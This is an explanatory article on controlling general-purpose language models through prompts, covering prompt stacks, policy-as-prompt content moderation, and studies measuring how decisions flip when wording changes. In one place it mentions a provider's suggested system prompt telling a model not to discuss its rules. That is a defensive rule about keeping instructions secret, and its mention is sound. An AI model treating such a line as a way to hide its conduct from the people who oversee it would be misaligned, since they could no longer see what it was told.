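# Steering general-purpose AI models with written prompts: how reliable it is, and how to measure the effect of prompt changes

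## What is a prompt stack, and what would steering a model by prompt require?

A prompt is the text that a language model receives before it answers. Organisations use prompts to control general-purpose models, which developers train for many tasks rather than specifically to apply a user's policies. An online forum may put its harassment rules in the prompt and ask the model which posts break them. A software company may use the prompt to list commands that an AI coding agent must never run. Neither organisation changes the model, so both rely on it to apply the written rules as their authors meant them.

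In most products, several parties write parts of the text the model reads. The prompt stack is all of that text together, and a layer is one part of it, with its own author and place.

### From prompt to output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token, based on the tokens so far. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. In content moderation, the answer may be a single word, "flag" or "allow", and the decision then depends on the probabilities of those two words.

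Because the software draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. Output often varies even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely token and should in theory produce the same text each time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from Thinking Machines, reports a test in which the same model received one request, for a text about the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and eight with "New York City".

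The texts differed because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of the result. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch, which depends on how many other people are using the service, changes that order. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a difference in the last digits is enough to change which one the model picks. When the researchers fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 texts came out identical. This variation between runs of the same prompt is called run-to-run noise. A one-word verdict is less likely to vary than a long biography, but the verdict on a borderline post can still change from run to run. If someone rewords a policy and a decision changes, it might have changed without the rewording.

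Developers train a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its calculations, until its output fits a set of examples. These changes persist whatever anyone later writes in the prompt. A prompt doesn't change the weights, and it has an effect only while it is part of the model's input. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (2024) describes fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) as generally the more effective way to influence behaviour. But many users can't fine-tune, because they lack the computing power or because the model's owner keeps the weights private, so the prompt is their main way to control the model.

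### The layers and who writes them

The stack has the most layers in agents, which are models that work through a task in several steps and use tools such as a file editor or a search engine. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026), a test of rule-following in coding agents, distinguishes six places where an instruction can appear. The table below adds two more layers, retrieved documents and earlier turns, which also reach the model as text.

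| Layer | Who writes it | What it typically holds |
|---|---|---|
| Platform defaults | The company that runs the agent platform | Standing instructions at the start of every run, which users usually cannot edit |
| System prompt | The developer of the application | The model's role, tone and general rules |
| Tool descriptions | The authors of each tool | What the tool does and how to use it |
| Skill descriptions | The authors of each skill | When to use a packaged procedure, and which rules apply to it |
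| Project files | The people who maintain a project | House rules, such as how to name files or when to run tests |
| Retrieved documents | Anyone, including strangers | Web pages, search results, database records |
| Earlier turns | The user and the model | The conversation so far |
| User's request | The user | The task at hand |

*SkillCODER* (2026) defines a system prompt as a persistent block of instructions that a service places before every call to the model, usually out of the end user's sight. A skill is a much longer document, with workflows, exceptions and worked examples, which the agent loads only when needed. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces part of a real coding agent's prompt, which contains a one-line description of each available skill and an instruction to load a skill first if it covers the task. The line a skill's author writes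 can therefore determine whether pages of further instructions enter the stack.

*Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement as a supply chain. The company that develops the model writes the first instructions, the organisation that deploys it adds its own, and the user comes last. Most of these parties see only what they wrote, and depending on the product, nobody may be well placed to know the full set. Some providers also forbid disclosure. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, for example, has suggested that its customers use a system prompt telling the model not to discuss its rules. A forum may therefore see its moderation results shift overnight without having changed its own text, and may have no way to inspect the text that did change.

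Instructions from different layers can conflict, so model developers specify an intended order of priority, called an instruction hierarchy. In OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, instructions from OpenAI, developers and users carry different levels of authority, and the higher level should prevail. Models do not always follow such an order.

### Policy-as-prompt and the older route

Before language models could follow written instructions, a platform that wanted to automate moderation had to turn its policy into labelled examples. Policy staff wrote guidelines, human annotators used them to label thousands of posts, and engineers trained a classifier (a model that sorts text into fixed categories) to reproduce the labels. The classifier "never actually sees the safety policy", as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) puts it, and has to infer the policy from the labelled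 posts.

That makes the policy laborious to change. If the forum decides to allow a certain kind of joke, the old labels for those jokes are wrong, and someone must correct them and retrain the classifier. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Spotify, notes that relabelling old data after a revision is often impractical. One classifier also cannot easily serve several platforms. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) points out that one platform may ban content that another permits or even promotes, so a model with a single fixed definition of harm will be wrong for some platforms.

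Policy-as-prompt, a term used by Palla and colleagues, removes the intermediate step of labelled data from this process. The platform puts the text of the policy into the prompt and asks the model to apply it. *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* (Willner and Chakrabarti, 2024) gives the simplest recipe, which is to write a policy document and send it to the model with the text to classify.

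The attraction for organisations is mostly speed. Someone can edit a paragraph in minutes, and the model receives the new rule with the next post it reads, without new data or training. In *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023), OpenAI claimed that its model shortened the cycle of policy changes from months to hours, though this is a vendor's figure for its own product. In the procedure OpenAI describes, policy experts label a small set of posts, and the model labels the same posts from the policy text without seeing the experts' answers. The experts then look at the disagreements, ask the model for its reasons, clarify the policy and repeat. This checking is separate from the edit, and the technique does not require an organisation to do it before an edit goes live.

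The older method, training a classifier on labelled examples, still has some advantages. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, a model it trained specifically to reason from written policies, and that reasoning through a policy for every post takes more time and computing power. Palla and colleagues point out that a large labelled dataset spreads the policy's intent over thousands of examples, so a few bad labels tend to average out, whereas a single ambiguous sentence in a prompt can affect every post it applies to. Willner and Chakrabarti, who had run trust and safety at OpenAI and civic integrity at Meta respectively, favoured prompting but called it "quite brittle" with the models of early 2024.

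### What the forum needs from its model

Suppose a forum uses a general-purpose model to flag posts for harassment. Its prompt stack has four parts. In the system prompt, the staff tell the model that it is a moderation assistant and must answer "flag" or "allow". The second part is a one-page harassment policy, which says that members may not insult or threaten other members but may criticise their arguments as harshly as they like. The third is a set of example posts, each with the correct decision. The last is the post to be judged.

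The staff now make one of two edits to the policy page. In the first, they turn its paragraphs into bullet points and replace "may not" with "must not". The rules are the same, so every post should get the same decision as before. In the second, they extend the ban from insults against members to insults against anyone, including public figures. A post reading "the mayor is a lying toad" was acceptable before and should now be flagged. Under both versions, an insult against a fellow member should be flagged and a question about bicycle tyres should not.

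These edits correspond to two requirements, which we can state exactly using *d(p, x)*, the model's decision on post *x* under policy text *p*.

- If *p′* is a rewording of *p* with the same meaning, then *d(p′, x)* should equal *d(p, x)* for every post.
- If *q* is a policy with a different meaning, then *d(q, x)* should differ from *d(p, x)* on the posts for which the two policies require different decisions, and on no others.

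A flip is a post that receives different decisions under two versions of a prompt. Prompt sensitivity is the tendency of a model's output to change when the prompt's wording or format changes but its meaning does not, so the flips it produces are unwanted. Steerability is the degree to which output changes as the policy requires when the policy's meaning changes. Some posts should then flip, and it is an error if they do not.

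A model can meet either requirement and fail the other. One model might ignore the policy page and judge every post by a general notion of harassment from its training. The bullet points won't change any of its decisions, so it looks stable, but it will keep allowing the insult to the mayor after the staff have banned it. Such a model is hard to detect while the forum's policy agrees with its default behaviour, meaning what it does when the rule is absent. Huang and colleagues built their benchmark around this difficulty, since an agent that follows a rule might have acted the same way without it. A steerable model can also be sensitive. It might correctly apply the extension to public figures and flag the post about the mayor, but also reverse its decisions on a dozen unrelated posts when the bullet points appear.

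OpenAI's 2023 announcement listed language models' sensitivity to "granular differences in wording" as an advantage. This sensitivity helps a policy writer when a small difference in wording changes the meaning, as between "members" and "anyone". But readers may disagree about whether replacing "must" with "should" weakens a rule or only changes its style. If the model's decision flips after that edit, it is hard to classify the flip as a correct response or an error until people agree on what the two texts mean.

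### Precision, recall and F1

To measure how well the model applies the policy, the forum needs a set of posts for which people have already decided the right answers. Suppose it has 100 such posts, 20 of which break the policy. The model flags 25 posts, of which 15 break the policy and 10 do not, so it misses 5 violations.

Precision is the share of flagged posts that deserved the flag: 15 of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the model caught: 15 of 20, or 75%. The two usually pull against each other, since a model that flags more freely will tend to catch more violations and also accuse more innocent members. F1 combines them into one number, their harmonic mean:

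F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean is low if either precision or recall is low. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is 85% in this example. A model that never flagged anything would still have 80% accuracy on the same posts, with a recall of zero, so F1 is more informative when violations are rare.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that on a public set of moderation examples, gpt-5-thinking, a general-purpose model, reached an F1 of 79.8%, and the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model reached 82.9%. On an internal test, the same two models scored only 43.2% and 46.3%. For that test, OpenAI supplied several policies at once and counted a text as correct only if the model classified it correctly under all of them. The two tests used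 different texts, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the scoring rule alone can lower scores considerably. A model that is right 90% of the time under each of five policies, with independent errors, would get all five right on only 59% of texts.

None of these scores can show whether the decision on an individual post has flipped. Suppose the forum's reworded policy also produces 15 correct flags, ten wrong ones and five misses, so that precision, recall and F1 stay the same. If the five misses and the ten wrong flags all fall on different posts from before, the decision changes on ten rule-breaking posts and 20 innocent ones, which makes 30 flips in 100 posts. That is the most these counts allow, and a real rewording may produce far fewer. Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when two versions with about the same overall accuracy give different decisions on individual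 cases. Palla and colleagues found this between versions of a moderation prompt whose accuracy was almost identical.

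## How much do decisions change when only the wording or format of a policy changes?

Early studies found that changing only a prompt's layout could greatly change a model's accuracy. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) varied only the layout of prompts for 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, such as the capitals in a label like "Passage", the punctuation after it, the spacing and the numbering of the answer options. With ten random layouts per task, the median gap between the best and the worst was 7.5 accuracy points. The largest gap, with the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2, was 76 points. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points over a larger set of 320 layouts. Larger models and more worked examples in the prompt did not remove the effect, and a layout that suited one model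 often did badly with another. *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023) tried 42 paraphrases of a prompt for labelling search results, and concluded that any one prompt's score is only a sample from a wider range.

Those models are now several generations old. Newer work still finds the effect, but it is typically smaller. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) compared 23 models on standard tests before and after rewording. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, changing the vocabulary lowered F1 by 3.38 points on average, and changing the sentence structure lowered it by 2.72. On MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, the loss from changed vocabulary was statistically significant for 22 of the 23 models. *Brittlebench* (2026), which also uses multiple-choice exams, reports sensitivity in every model it covers. The exam questions in these studies don't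 include a policy for the model to apply.

### The Spotify experiments

Palla and colleagues tested something much closer to the forum's first edit. Moderators from a music platform helped them build a set of 2,115 requests that users had typed to generate playlists, each labelled as harmless or as a violation of one policy. There were sixteen categories, and the main results cover six, including hate, self-harm, sexual content and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules). The prompt assigned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the role of content moderation assistant and listed each category's name and policy text. The software restricted the model's output to the listed category names, so no answer could count as wrong just for its phrasing.

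The researchers then rewrote the policy text in five styles:

- The punctuated version moved and removed punctuation marks, so that the hate policy spoke of "a, person or group, of people".
- The structured version used sections and bullet points.
- The concise version cut the text down.
- The verbose version padded it out.
- The annotator-friendly version put it in plain language for human readers.

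Averaged over five runs, the structured version was the most accurate and the verbose version the least. The punctuated and concise versions scored 0.7890 and 0.7897, a gap that could easily be due to chance. If the two versions were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would still appear about 63% of the time (p = 0.631). Accuracy also differed between plain text, XML, YAML and JSON (the last three are notations that programmers use to mark the structure of data).

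The five versions may not all mean the same thing. The original hate policy covers requests that incite violence or hatred. The verbose version covers requests with "the potential to incite or provoke" violence or hatred, which is a lower bar, so a careful human moderator might flag more requests under it. The annotator-friendly version replaces a clause about systemic discrimination with "other similar traits". Some of the changed decisions may therefore be reasonable responses to a slightly different rule. This is a weak explanation for changes under the punctuated version, which kept the same words.

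A separate experiment varied the amount of policy text. The shortest hate policy was one sentence about inciting violence or hatred against people because of characteristics such as race or religion. Longer versions also covered slurs, dehumanising statements and the glorification of hate groups. Average accuracy rose as the policies became more detailed, although accuracy in individual categories went up and down. Each addition changed the policy's meaning by settling cases that the shorter text had left open. Together with the poor result of the verbose version, this suggests that extra text helps only when it adds rules. The evidence comes from one small model tested on one set of requests.

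The appendix reports results by category using F-beta, a variant of F1 that can give recall more or less weight than precision. F-beta stayed fairly high and stable for harmless requests and self-harm, but varied a good deal for jailbreaks, harm and illegal goods. When the researchers repeated the test with models of different sizes from several providers, larger models were less sensitive to the style of the prompt, but still affected by it. The most capable models had almost the same average accuracy with the structured and annotator-friendly versions, but their accuracy on hate was about five points higher with the annotator-friendly version.

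### Equal accuracy, different decisions

That last result is an example of predictive multiplicity. The punctuated and concise versions are each 79% accurate, so each leads to a wrong decision on 21% of requests. Their decisions would never differ if they made the same mistakes, and would differ on 42% of requests if no request were wrong under both. With only two possible answers and statistically independent errors, they would differ on 2 × 0.79 × 0.21, or about 33%, of requests.

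Real figures should usually be lower, because a request that is hard to judge under one wording tends to be hard under another. Accuracy alone cannot narrow the range much, but a difference in accuracy within one category does set a minimum. If accuracy on hate differs by five points between two versions, at least five in every 100 hateful requests received a different decision. Palla and colleagues report accuracy by category but not how many decisions changed, so the full extent of the disagreement between their versions is unknown. Some of it may also be random variation between runs.

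The choice between two equally accurate versions can matter to a member whose post the model removes, because the other version might have left the same post up under the same rule. The forum's staff may see the versions as interchangeable and choose between them by taste. They can tell the member which rule the model applied, but they can't honestly say that the rule required this outcome. If she appeals, they will find it hard to establish what went wrong because, as Palla and colleagues point out, the cause may be the policy's language, the model's interpretation of it, or the interaction between the two.

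A new version of the policy can also shift errors from one group of people to another. If the staff adopt a version that catches more hate but wrongly flags more harmless jokes, the change helps members who were targets of abuse but hurts those who joke.

### Rewording the instruction to an LLM judge

To count how many decisions flip because of wording, a researcher has to run the same items under both wordings, and run each wording twice to see how often decisions change when the wording stays the same. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) did this for LLM judges, which are language models that score or classify text, often the output of other models. A moderation model does essentially the same task, since it reads a text and returns a label from a fixed set.

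Their test uses 880 items from collections that people had already labelled and covers 25 models from eight developers, not including OpenAI. Each item comes with two wordings of a short instruction. One pair is "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", both requiring a one-word yes or no. The researchers took the rate at which a model's answers agreed across the two wordings and subtracted the rate at which they agreed when the same prompt was repeated. The table gives the average loss of agreement as additional flips per 100 items.

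| Task | Possible answers | Extra flips per 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| Rate how well a summary holds together | 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| Decide whether a statement is correct | Yes or no | 5.7 |
| Choose the better of two responses | A or B | 4.5 |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 |

Models from the same developer share training data and methods, so 25 models provide fewer than 25 independent pieces of evidence. When Bellibatlu and colleagues accounted for this, only the first two losses were clearly above two flips per 100, their threshold for practical importance. They acknowledge that they set this threshold after they had the first model's results.

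Much of the difference between the tasks comes from the answer scale. When the researchers reduced the five ratings to "high" and "low", the loss on the summary task fell from 18.1 to 7.4, and most of the original disagreements were by a single point. A forum that asks its model to rate the severity of a post from 1 to 5 should therefore expect answers to change more often than one that asks for "flag" or "allow". Two-way answers may also hide some instability. If a rewording lowers the probability of "flag" from 95% to 60%, "flag" is still the most likely answer, so the model appears unaffected.

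The models differed widely in how much the wording changed their ratings. On the summary task, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 gave the same rating every time the prompt was repeated, but its ratings under the two wordings agreed on only 66.8% of items. For Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, agreement fell by only 6.2 points on that task and 1.6 on factual correctness. Model size did not reliably predict the drop. Among three Qwen 3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, agreement on factual correctness fell by 6.0, 4.2 and 4.4 points, a less regular pattern than the one in the Spotify appendix.

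A small loss can also be misleading. DeepSeek V4 Flash appeared to lose only 5.4 points on the summary task, but it gave a different rating on a third of the items even when the prompt was identical, so there was less agreement for rewording to reduce. The same thing happened when Claude Haiku 4.5 ran through an agent harness (the software that runs a model as an agent), which sent the items in batches of fifty. On the summary task, its agreement with itself on identical prompts fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and its agreement across wordings fell from 79.2% to 56.0%. The measured loss from rewording shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4, even though the ratings had become less reliable. The averages in the table therefore leave out cases where a model agreed with itself less than 90% of the time. Including them lowers the summary figure to 15.8 and makes little difference to the rest.

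These findings depend on the paired instructions asking for the same judgment. The researchers checked mechanically that both members of a pair allowed the same answers and that "yes" meant the same thing in each, but nobody independently rated the forty pairs for equivalence. They added the check on "yes" after withdrawing an earlier version of the test, in which one instruction reversed the meanings of yes and no, so a model that answered both correctly appeared inconsistent. The instructions are also only a sentence or two long. A one-page policy has many more places where rewording could matter, but its detail might also leave less open to interpretation, and these results don't show which effect is stronger.

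### Different authors, different contents

In practice, another person often writes the second version of a prompt from scratch. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, asked 15 language models and 15 people with experience in search research to write prompts for judging whether a passage is relevant to a search query. Working from the same guidelines, each wrote one prompt for a yes-or-no judgment, one for a rating from 0 to 3 and one for choosing between two passages. Of the 90 prompts, 72 were usable. Three models then applied these to passages that human assessors had already judged.

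For yes-or-no judgments, the researchers measured agreement with the human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With GPT-4o as the judge, the prompts written by language models averaged 0.434, with a variance of 0.003. The prompts written by people averaged 0.270, with a variance of 0.098, about thirty times as large. Competent people who had read the same task description therefore got labels of very different quality from the same model. No prompt was consistently the best across all three models. On the 0-to-3 scale, however, an established prompt called UMBRELA did well with each of them, perhaps because it breaks relevance into narrower points, such as whether a passage is trustworthy and fits the searcher's intent.

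Arabzadeh and Clarke conclude that ratings on the 0-to-3 scale are the most sensitive to the prompt, which would fit the *JudgeSense* result for five-point ratings. But in four of their six combinations of judge and type of author, the variance is lowest for that scale. Agreement on that scale was poor to begin with, and with the Mistral model it was close to zero under almost any prompt, which left little room for it to vary.

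In *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model marked 153 undergraduate essays from three British universities under 27 prompts. The prompts combined three choices, each with three options. The first was how much of the marking criteria to include, from none to the full scheme. The second was whether to tell the model how marks are usually distributed and warn it against bunching them in the middle. The third was whether the model should give a mark directly or work through the essay in steps first.

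These prompts differ in content, so the results do not strictly measure sensitivity to wording, but they do show how much depends on choices that an organisation may think of as drafting. At one university, the best combination of model and prompt had a typical error of 5.84 marks out of 100, and the worst had 10.94. Giving every essay the average mark would have produced an error of 6.95, so the worst combination did worse than this simple baseline. The best combination used Gemini and the worst used Claude, so the gap reflects the choice of model as well as the prompt. Picking the best and worst after seeing the results also makes the gap look larger than it would be on new essays.

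The prompt feature with the largest effect differed by model. The amount of marking criteria accounted for 57% of the variation in error among Gemini's 27 prompts but had no significant effect for GPT-5.4 or Claude. For those two, the largest factor was whether the model marked directly or in steps, which accounted for 35% and 32% of the variation, respectively. These percentages are rough, and the plausible range for Gemini's is 29% to 78%. When measured essay by essay, the prompt accounted for at most 2% of the variation in marks, because the quality of the essay mattered far more. Corsi and colleagues note that a prompt with a consistent bias may shift each essay by only two or three marks, which is enough to change the grade of a student just below a boundary.

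### Which changes matter most

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications* (Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of change by testing 11 models on four office tasks: summarising a support case, summarising a chat, answering a question from documents and extracting details into a form. The material was synthetic, generated from 420 descriptions of IT problems. The score for each change is the percentage of cases in which the output's content and rated quality did not both change. The first row of the table gives the score for rerunning the prompt unchanged.

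| What changed | Average of 11 models | GPT 5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3 | 93.3 | 92.8 |
| Spelling, punctuation, tone or phrasing | 85.5 | 90.7 | 76.2 |
| Required output format, such as JSON | 84.0 | 91.3 | 74.5 |
| Input in one language, output in another | 82.1 | 90.6 | 53.4 |
| Whole task in another language | 79.2 | 89.1 | 57.0 |
| Order of the parts of the prompt | 76.3 | 91.2 | 63.3 |

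On average, small textual edits did the least damage and changes of order did the most, although the paper's text describes changes of language as the most harmful. The average for order is less certain than it looks, because two models' scores varied by around 20 points between repetitions of the whole test. The score also counts improvements in quality as changes, and for most tasks another language model, GPT 4.1, rated the quality, so the ratings may themselves be sensitive to wording. Some of the small edits, such as misspellings, were made to the user's text rather than to the instructions, so the second row is only a loose guide to the effect of rewording a policy.

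The differences between models are at least as large as those between kinds of change. GPT 5.2 stayed within about three points of its baseline for every change except a full change of language, while Llama 3.1 8B lost more than 16 points from small edits alone. Size does not fully explain the gap, since another 8-billion-parameter model, Ministral 3 8B, scored better overall than the 120-billion-parameter GPT OSS.

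If the forum uses one of the steadier models and asks only for "flag" or "allow", turning its policy into bullet points may change a few decisions in every 100, or fewer, beyond the usual noise. At two in 100, a forum that screens 10,000 posts a day would see 200 different decisions a day. This assumes that its posts are as hard to judge as the items in these tests, and most are probably easier. A model is unlikely to flag a question about bicycle tyres under any wording of a harassment policy. Most of the changes will be on posts for which "flag" and "allow" were already close in probability, which are often the ones members argue about.

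## Is prompt sensitivity a fault of the model or of the measurement?

Some of the prompt sensitivity that researchers report comes from the way they score answers. Suppose the answer key says "50 years" and a model writes "Fifty years". The answer is right, but a program that counts matching words gives it half marks. If a reworded prompt leads the model to write the number in digits, the score rises although the answer means the same. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that scoring errors like this account for much of the prompt sensitivity reported in the literature.

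The study tested seven models on six sets of questions, with twelve prompt templates for each. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral), and three were commercial (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). The multiple-choice templates differed in the wording of the instruction, the labels on the options and the answer format they requested.

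The researchers scored the models using two methods. The first method used automatic rules of the kind common in earlier studies. For multiple-choice questions, the software compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the options, without reading a written answer. For most free-form answers, it matched words or extracted a mathematical expression. The second method used an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which read the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, and decided whether the two answers meant the same thing.

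On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under the automatic rule ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the LLM judge, it was half a point. One template asked for the answer in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". Comparing the probabilities of the bare options may not reliably predict what a model would write after those words.

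The models' ranking also varied less from template to template. The table shows the average agreement between rankings, where 1 means the same order every time and 0 means no relation.

| Question set | Models compared | Automatic rule | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | Llama 3.1 and 3 commercial | 0.59 | 0.87 |
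| MATH | All 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The MATH result supports the argument well. Its automatic scoring rule simplifies algebraic expressions before comparing them, so it does as well as the LLM judge. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, supports the argument less, because the ranking of the open models still changed a good deal across templates. Adding the three commercial models raises the consistency of the ranking to 0.90, probably because they beat the open ones under almost any template.

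Older models show the same pattern. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the standard deviation fell from 14 points to 2 when the LLM judge replaced the automatic rule. This drop is a good reason to doubt some of the very large gaps reported for models of that generation.

### When the output is the decision

Hua and colleagues' own data suggest how often individual answers change while accuracy stays steady. Three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each set under all twelve templates. The twelve answers to a question were all correct or all wrong for 73% of the questions overall, and for 52% of those from GPQA.

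The researchers present these figures as evidence of stability, but they also mean that on 27% of questions, some templates produced a right answer and others a wrong one. Any two templates disagree less often than that, because twelve give more chances for a change. On each of these questions, 11 of the 66 possible pairs disagree if one template differs from the other eleven, and 36 disagree if the templates split six and six. Two templates picked at random would therefore disagree on between 4.5% and 15% of all questions. A few of these changes have another cause, since the MATH templates also used different worked examples.

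The objection applies where a scoring program misreads what a model wrote. In moderation, the model's output is the decision. If the forum's model answers "allow" when the policy is in paragraphs and "flag" when it is in bullet points, no LLM judge could find that the two answers mean the same thing. Both the Spotify researchers and Bellibatlu and colleagues used fixed sets of short answers, so misread phrasing can explain little of the sensitivity they found.

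Software can still misread the model's answer in a live system. The model might write "this post can stay up" while the forum's software searches only for the word "allow" and removes everything else. The member loses her post whether the model misjudged it or the software misread the answer, but the staff can fix a misreading in the software, for example by restricting the output to two words.

An LLM judge also has a prompt, and its verdicts may depend on the wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two equivalent prompts that asked which of two responses was better, running each 20 times on ten questions. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under both prompts on eight of the questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on seven. Ten questions is a small sample, and choosing the better response is harder than checking an answer against a key. When checking answers, Hua and colleagues' judge agreed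 closely with the human markers, with a kappa of 0.92 overall. Agreement was lower on NarrativeQA, at 0.67, but the human markers also agreed less with one another there. Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge barely changed the ARC-Challenge results. Hua and colleagues don't report rewording the judge's prompt.

### The same changes given to people

Flips would look less like a defect of models if people also changed their answers when instructions were reworded. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) tested the same prompt changes on human annotators and five open models, the largest being the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The tasks were to rate how offensive a text was and to name the emotion in it. Ten people answered for each combination of text and prompt, and each model answered 100 times. No annotator saw more than one version of the instructions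 for a task.

The researchers compared the spread of answers under each changed prompt with the spread under the original. For people, the table shows whether the shift was statistically significant. For models, it gives the lowest and highest of the five distances. A distance of 0 means the spread did not change.

| Change to the instruction | Offensiveness: people | Offensiveness: models | Emotion: people | Emotion: models |
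|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different set of labels | Shifted | 0.35–0.57 | Shifted | 0.35–0.48 |
| Order of the labels | Shifted | 0.18–0.48 | No clear shift | 0.12–0.25 |
| Typing errors in the labels | No clear shift | 0.09–0.51 | Shifted | 0.14–0.35 |
| Request for a confidence score | Shifted | 0.19–0.43 | No clear shift | 0.09–0.22 |
| Labels in capitals | No clear shift | 0.11–0.45 | No clear shift | 0.04–0.20 |
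| Appeal to be careful | No clear shift | 0.04–0.15 | Shifted | 0.04–0.09 |
| Conjunction in the list of labels | No clear shift | 0.03–0.10 | No clear shift | 0.02–0.04 |

A different set of labels changed the answers of both people and models. Part of that shift is unavoidable, since nobody can choose a label that is no longer on the list. Capital letters are the clearest case of a change that affected only models, and some models much more than others. On the emotion task, an appeal to be careful changed people's answers but hardly changed the models' answers.

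Li and colleagues conclude that typing errors and the order of the labels affect people less than models. Their own tests make this less clear, because each of those changes significantly shifted people's answers on one of the two tasks. Ten human answers per text are too few to detect small shifts, and with nine tests per task, about one of the 18 would look significant by chance. The small human sample also explains why people's average distance from the original, 0.32, was higher than the models' 0.22. The human figure hardly varied from one change to another, while the models' figure varied a great deal, which suggests that most of the human figure was sampling noise.

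### What standard of stability is fair?

No team of human moderators would reach the same decision on every post, so it would be unfair to require that of a model. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) and 13 models each coded 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, using the same written rules. All but one older model agreed with the three human coders about as often as the coders agreed with one another. The models also disagreed with one another most on the texts that divided the coders. Clarifying a vague rule raised agreement among people, and between people and the more capable models.

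These results suggest that the forum should require its model to make the same decision when the policy is reworded, but only on posts that trained moderators agree about. When the moderators are split, the staff should expect some decisions to flip, and they can clarify the rule or have a person decide.

However, human disagreement only partly excuses the models' behaviour. Nakamura and colleagues compared different people applying the same rules, whereas a flip is a single model changing its decision when a rule is reworded. A model's flips can also do more damage than disagreement within a team. Ten moderators with different habits partly offset one another, but a single prompt applies to every post, so one edit can shift all the borderline decisions in the same direction at once.

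### Are stronger models steadier?

The best evidence that some models are largely insensitive to prompt changes comes from questions with a settled right answer. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three prompts. The first contained only the question, the second described an expert tutor and a method of reasoning, and the third required a single-letter answer. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%. A formal test showed that the accuracy of GPT-5 and of Claude Opus 4 stayed within two percentage points across the prompts. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters scored around 60%, and their results were too variable to establish this.

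High accuracy also limits how many answers can flip between right and wrong. GPT-5 had error rates of 1.2% and 1.4% under two prompts, so at most 2.6% of its answers could flip, compared with up to 42% for the two equally accurate Spotify prompts. For a forum, this limit applies only to posts where the policy clearly settles the answer.

Results on other kinds of change are mixed. *Brittlebench* measured how many accuracy points each model lost, on average over six exams, under the most harmful change of each type:

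| Type of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| Typing errors and similar damage to words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Stray characters around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |

The commercial models were much steadier when the researchers added stray characters, but they had little or no advantage with damaged words. GPT-5 did worst with paraphrases. Asking Claude to reason step by step before answering reduced its average loss from damaged words only slightly, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

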